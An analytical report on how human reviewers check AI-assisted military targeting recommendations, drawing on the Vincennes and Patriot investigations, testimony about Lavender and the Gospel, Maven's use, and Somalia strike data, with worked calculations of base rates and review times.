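Reviewers' response to the flags will depend heavily on the second figure. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 planned targets have changed from military to civilian use, and that the software flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. The software would produce 40 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one flag in 13 would be right. The other ten civilian buildings would not be flagged. Staff who had cleared a dozen false alarms in a row might rush the next check, and commanders short of time might bypass the flags, as they reportedly bypassed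 the earlier warnings.

Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases, whatever its settings. If an analyst sees a flag, confirms that a building is now a school and removes it from a strike plan, the official entry will still describe a naval base until somebody changes it separately. Like the analyst's note from 2019, a correction made only in Maven would be accurate but unavailable to anyone working from the official record.

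Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. People are therefore responsible for updating the database, and a flag helps only if they have the time and authority to act on it.

### The USS Vincennes

In the best-known older case, the correct information was aboard the ship that fired, the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down.

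Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's formal investigation, could compare the crew's memories with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the captain had heard that it was an F-14, a fighter Iran also flew, and that it was descending towards the ship.

The display made the mistake about altitude easier to make. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but the large screens in front of the captain did not show it. Operators read it as a number on a small console and had to compare it with earlier numbers from memory to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and recommended changing the large displays so that they could show altitude.

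The mistake about identity had a different cause. An operator reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's investigation found that the operator had probably left the equipment set to receive signals from the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code may therefore have been genuine but have come from another plane. The crew did not know the position of the aircraft that had sent it.

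This complicates the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The system held data that fitted a civilian flight, but according to Fogarty, the crew identified the aircraft themselves, using their judgement of several pieces of data. A label reading "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol might have corrected their mistake, whereas an explanation of the software would not have.

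Fogarty also thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. Even a better screen might not have helped a crew that was already in a battle and expected an attack.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

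A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. This happened because the aircraft's flight matched criteria that designers had written to cover many such missiles from around the world. The board considered the criteria much too broad and thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

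Somebody had written this assumption down, and anyone with the right documents could have read it long before the war. During the engagement, the crew saw only the resulting symbol, which showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their system had challenged the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

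An accurate explanation, such as "speed and angle of descent match an anti-radiation missile", would have helped only a crew that knew a Tornado coming in to land could look the same. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and did not cover threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed a friendly aircraft. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

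The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It said that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It also pointed to the many opportunities for error, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the chance of a fatal misclassification were only one in a million for each independent observation, the chance of at least one would be 63% over a million observations and 95% over three million.

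The three cases needed different remedies. At Minab, somebody needed to get a fact from one database into another. On the Vincennes, the captain needed information that was already on a colleague's console. In the Patriot case, somebody needed to question the rule before the war, because a minute was too short to do it during an attack.

### Errors that leave no investigation

Investigators can reconstruct a chain of events in far more detail than any experiment can. They can show that a note existed, that a screen lacked a number or that a rule was too broad. But they usually start from a strike that killed the wrong people, so they seldom see cases where a reviewer noticed the problem.

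Two hypothetical forces could each carry out ten wrong strikes, even if reviewers in one caught 990 of 1,000 wrong recommendations and reviewers in the other caught none of ten. Investigations of the strikes could describe very similar failures in both forces, and the reports would not show that one had excellent reviewers while the other had reviewers who approved everything.

Even the number of wrong strikes is in dispute, and a force will not investigate what its reviewers saw in a strike it does not count as its own. Iran's education ministry said in early March that at least 66 schools had been damaged or destroyed, and Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) repeats the figure. Cooper told Congress that his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 incidents from a New York Times article and that only Minab matched an American strike. The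 UN mission attributes another attack, on a sports hall in Lamerd where 22 people died, to American missiles, but the United States denies carrying it out.

Hindsight also makes the missing fact look more obvious than it was. The analyst who noted a school in Minab turned out to be right, but the same intelligence systems may contain many other notes that buildings have changed use, some of them mistaken. Nobody outside has reported how many such notes exist or how often they prove correct.

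The work on North Korean targets suggests that staff can catch many outdated entries when commanders give them a year to do it. But the published account does not include how many of those entries were for places that had become civilian. A force could supply the missing figures by recording every recommendation its reviewers reject, along with the fact that revealed the error and where they found it.

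## Testimony, interviews and field data from systems in use

Without such records, outsiders learn about routine reviews mainly from reviewers, from researchers and journalists who have interviewed them, and from groups that count deaths.

### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that reportedly scores Gaza's residents. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark people as suspects for assassination, and that the list at one point held 37,000 men whom the software had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

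According to a passage that Longreads (2024) quotes from the article, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. Another, whom Common Dreams identifies as "B.", described verifying targets in a few seconds.

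This testimony does not establish that Lavender hid its reasons. Reviewers may have been able to open the raw intelligence easily, but according to the officers, nobody had to. The number of names also does not fully explain why the reviews were so quick. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who gave each target 20 seconds and did "dozens of them every day". At that rate, even 60 targets would take only 20 minutes. Fifty reviewers could have given all 37,000 names ten minutes each in about 15 eight-hour days.

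The officer may have had other duties, and sources described strong pressure to produce more targets. One source defended the short reviews, saying that a junior militant did not justify the staff and time, so the army accepted the software's margin of error. If that was the policy, a better on-screen explanation would have made little difference.

The officers' accounts also don't make clear how Lavender scored people in Gaza. Frequent changes of phone number reportedly counted against a person, but outsiders don't know the other signs or their weights, so they can't tell how many mistakes a reviewer would have caught by reading the signs.

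### The 10% error rate

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the magazine's 10% error rate for Lavender. The figure reportedly came from a sample of the list in which 90% of the names were correct, after which the army approved the system for wide use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong.

A sample of flagged names measures the share that are correct only at the threshold in use when the army took the sample. Suppose a list has 20,000 names, of which 90% are correct, and headquarters lowers the threshold, adding 10,000 names of which only 60% are correct. The longer list has 24,000 correct names out of 30,000, or 80%. An officer who still relied on the old sample would expect 3,000 errors when there were 6,000. Officials reportedly lowered a threshold in the first weeks of the war, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone then took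 a new sample.

The figure also depends on how the checkers decided that a name was correct. If they relied on the same phone records that had produced the score, they could have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as correct.

### What the Israeli military said

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions. Vision of Humanity describes a two-step review in which an analyst who accepted a target passed it to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike.

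The officers had direct experience and gave details that reflect badly on themselves, but they were anonymous, and six people can't show how thousands of other reviews went. Fortune (2024) reports that Abraham's magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation. The military has the files and could have published review times or the number of names its analysts rejected, but its statement described rules instead.

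Both accounts could be partly true if the directives required an independent examination but officers under pressure did it only cursorily. They still conflict on whether officers had to look beyond Lavender's output at all. The testimony is better evidence of what some officers did early in the war, and the military's statement of what its written rules required. Logs of which documents each officer opened could settle the matter, if the system kept them.

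### The Gospel and its missing examples

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and generates them "almost automatically", according to an earlier magazine report cited by The Conversation. How much faster it works than people is uncertain. A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel could produce 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 50 to 120 times as fast, well below the 700-fold increase implied by figures from Israeli officials. Even at the lower estimate, the same 20 officers would have far too little time to verify each target as they had before.

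A report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, an American think tank, found that the Gospel's data included examples of targets but not of non-targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence on sites they had examined and cleared. A model trained on such data would have little basis for telling an ordinary workshop from a rocket workshop. Someone reviewing a single building would see no sign of this gap. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since corrected it.

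A senior military source told the Guardian that Israeli staff used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the measurement "very accurate". A reviewer couldn't tell from the colour alone where the limits between colours lay or how the software counted people who had left their phones behind.

### Maven in an army exercise

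*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed and used Maven. Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They studied how the military managed to build the platform, and deliberately left out many details of an operational system.

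Maven highlights images for an intelligence analyst to review. It then sends the file to the officers who choose targets, to the units that fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Users can choose which algorithms to apply. What each person sees depends on their role and security clearance. This protects secrets and makes it easier to work with allies, but it could prevent the person approving a strike from opening the image that made an analyst doubtful.

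Many soldiers were sceptical at first. After gaining experience, some switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had fallen. On another occasion, soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and worked with its developers to improve it.

These episodes support Wood's argument for handlers, because the soldiers seem to have recognised the problem through familiarity. They also got better feedback than they would in a war, since they were firing at practice targets. However, a model that has begun putting boxes around many of the wrong things is easier to notice than one wrong label in a file that otherwise looks normal.

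Familiarity with Maven may also go out of date quickly. The corps developed and tested in 90-day cycles, companies joined and left, and several suppliers sometimes competed on the same task. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, mentions that the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. An analyst who had learned one model's weaknesses might be reviewing another company's labels a few months later.

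### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson also interviewed an army artillery targeter who doubted the software at first but was later won over. According to GZERO Media (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, and could see little of why Maven had flagged them. His change of attitude fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that consistently accurate automation makes people less careful. This is one man's account, reported by a journalist, and accepting a possible target is not the same as approving a strike. But it bears more directly on whether reviewers can see why a machine recommended a target than most of the testimony about Lavender does.

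GZERO Media also reports, citing Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. The review of her book attributes the five-fold increase to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages the Maven programme.

Another widely repeated figure, 1,000 decisions an hour, is less reliable as a description of current practice. Probasco presents it as a rate army leaders hoped to achieve, and it includes decisions to dismiss a target. Airwars, citing a speech by the NGA's then director, treats it as a rate Maven has already reached. Kept up for a day, it would mean 24,000 decisions, almost five times the number of targets Manson gives. The figure may describe short bursts or include very quick dismissals, but it is safer to treat it as a goal.

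Reports still differ on what the language model Claude contributed in the war with Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. Defense One reported that Claude did not directly recommend targets. Both accounts could be right if Claude summarised and connected evidence that other modules had ranked. In that case, the reviewer would have had to check both the ranking and the summary.

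### The pace of the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month, while Brennan gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. Brennan's figures work out to about one target every four minutes.

Reviewers may have had more than four minutes per target, because many people can work on different files at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the thousand strikes on the first day were not necessarily the result of AI, though her reporting indicates that the military was using Maven with both computer vision and Claude.

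Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These are judgements by informed critics, and a log of how long each file stayed open would be better evidence.

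Faster software does not have to reduce the time for review. Brennan cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Commanders could use time saved this way to let an analyst study the latest image for longer. But Feldstein thinks militaries are mainly using these systems to produce as many high-value targets as possible.

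A fast campaign can also make later recommendations less reliable, because once a force has struck many of the real targets, fewer remain among the places or people that the software searches. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, and to solve that problem the army created the directorate that uses the Gospel.

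In the earlier base-rate example, 15% of the flags were right when the population included 1,000 members of an armed group. If the army had already killed or captured 500 of them, the same software would flag 450 of the remaining members and 4,950 other people, so only about 8% of the flags would be right. Reviewers would therefore need to be stricter just as commanders were asking for more targets.

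### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to look for a change after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven there, according to Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The table's last column and its deaths per strike follow from those results.

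| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

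The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 before to 31 or 32 of 153 after, but this is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. If the risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes had also changed in 2017, a few months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Before then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let less senior commanders approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without new software.

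Amnesty International's count suggests that the increase began with the new rules. Amnesty recorded 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after the designation, which was more than in the previous five years combined. It recorded 47 in 2018. Both totals average just under four strikes a month, so on this count the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. It rose sharply only in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Comparing the last nine months of 2017 with all of 2018 would be fairer, because the looser rules applied throughout, but it would involve even fewer strikes.

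The records are uneven. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people doing the counting changed after Maven arrived. The page estimates that declared or likely American actions since 2007 had killed at least 91 civilians. Shabibi's minimum for the four years alone is 104, which suggests that the newer analysis includes strikes that researchers attribute to the United States with less certainty. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations.

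Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the data do not show that Maven increased harm either. The data also concern early detection software, which reached Somalia before Palantir replaced Google on the project and long before Maven included language models. A Palantir spokesperson told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the quoted reply includes no figures.

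### Finding out which strikes used AI

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, in the same area and under the same rules. The US military may be unable to produce that information even for its own use.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said afterwards that computer vision had helped to identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

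Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it was used at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because an investigation can't rule out a contribution that nobody recorded. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used to choose targets.

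The NGA has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed attached when an analyst copied a detection into a target file, the commander and a later investigator could see where the detection came from. Without it, the commander might mistake a model's label for an analyst's judgement.

### The car at Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's detection may have been correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

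A survivor named Barakat told NPR that two friends had been driving him home after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat a vehicle near the raid as a threat. A saliency map would have highlighted the car and a well-calibrated score would have been high, but neither would have shown who was inside or why they were on that road.

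In such a case, even an accurate detection can increase the danger to civilians. Without Maven, the observers might never have noticed the car, or they might have noticed it later and fired anyway. The published account does not establish what the commander saw on the screen or what else he or she knew, but it shows why counting wrong labels would underestimate the mistakes that result from using a system.

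### What users ask for and what they have time to read

The soldiers in Probasco's study wanted algorithms that kept working when the weather changed, and they switched off the ones that didn't. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent it, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Brennan wants analysts to know when to question a machine's recommendation, and for that they need some indication of where it might be wrong.

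Whether they could read that indication depends on the time available. The table shows how many words someone could read in each reported or implied review time, at 240 words a minute. The last two rows are based on a cell of 20 people who share the work equally and do nothing else. In the second of these rows, each person works a 12-hour shift.

| Pace | Time per target | Words a reviewer could read |
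|---|---|---|
| One officer's account of Lavender | 20 seconds | 80 |
| Maven, 5,000 targets a day | 173 seconds | 690 |
| The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds | 290 |

The last two rows are illustrative because a real cell could be larger and would spread its time unevenly. None of these reviewers would have time to read the 3,000 words of reasoning that some language models write, and reading is only the first part of a check.

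A useful warning can be much shorter. For the yard at the edge of town, the screen could show "Database entry nine years old. Load covered. Current owner not checked." An officer could read those 11 words in about three seconds. Finding out who owns the yard, or sending a drone for another look, would take far longer than any time in the table. The officer would need the authority to hold the file until the answer arrived, but the yard's approval screen only has buttons to approve or refuse.
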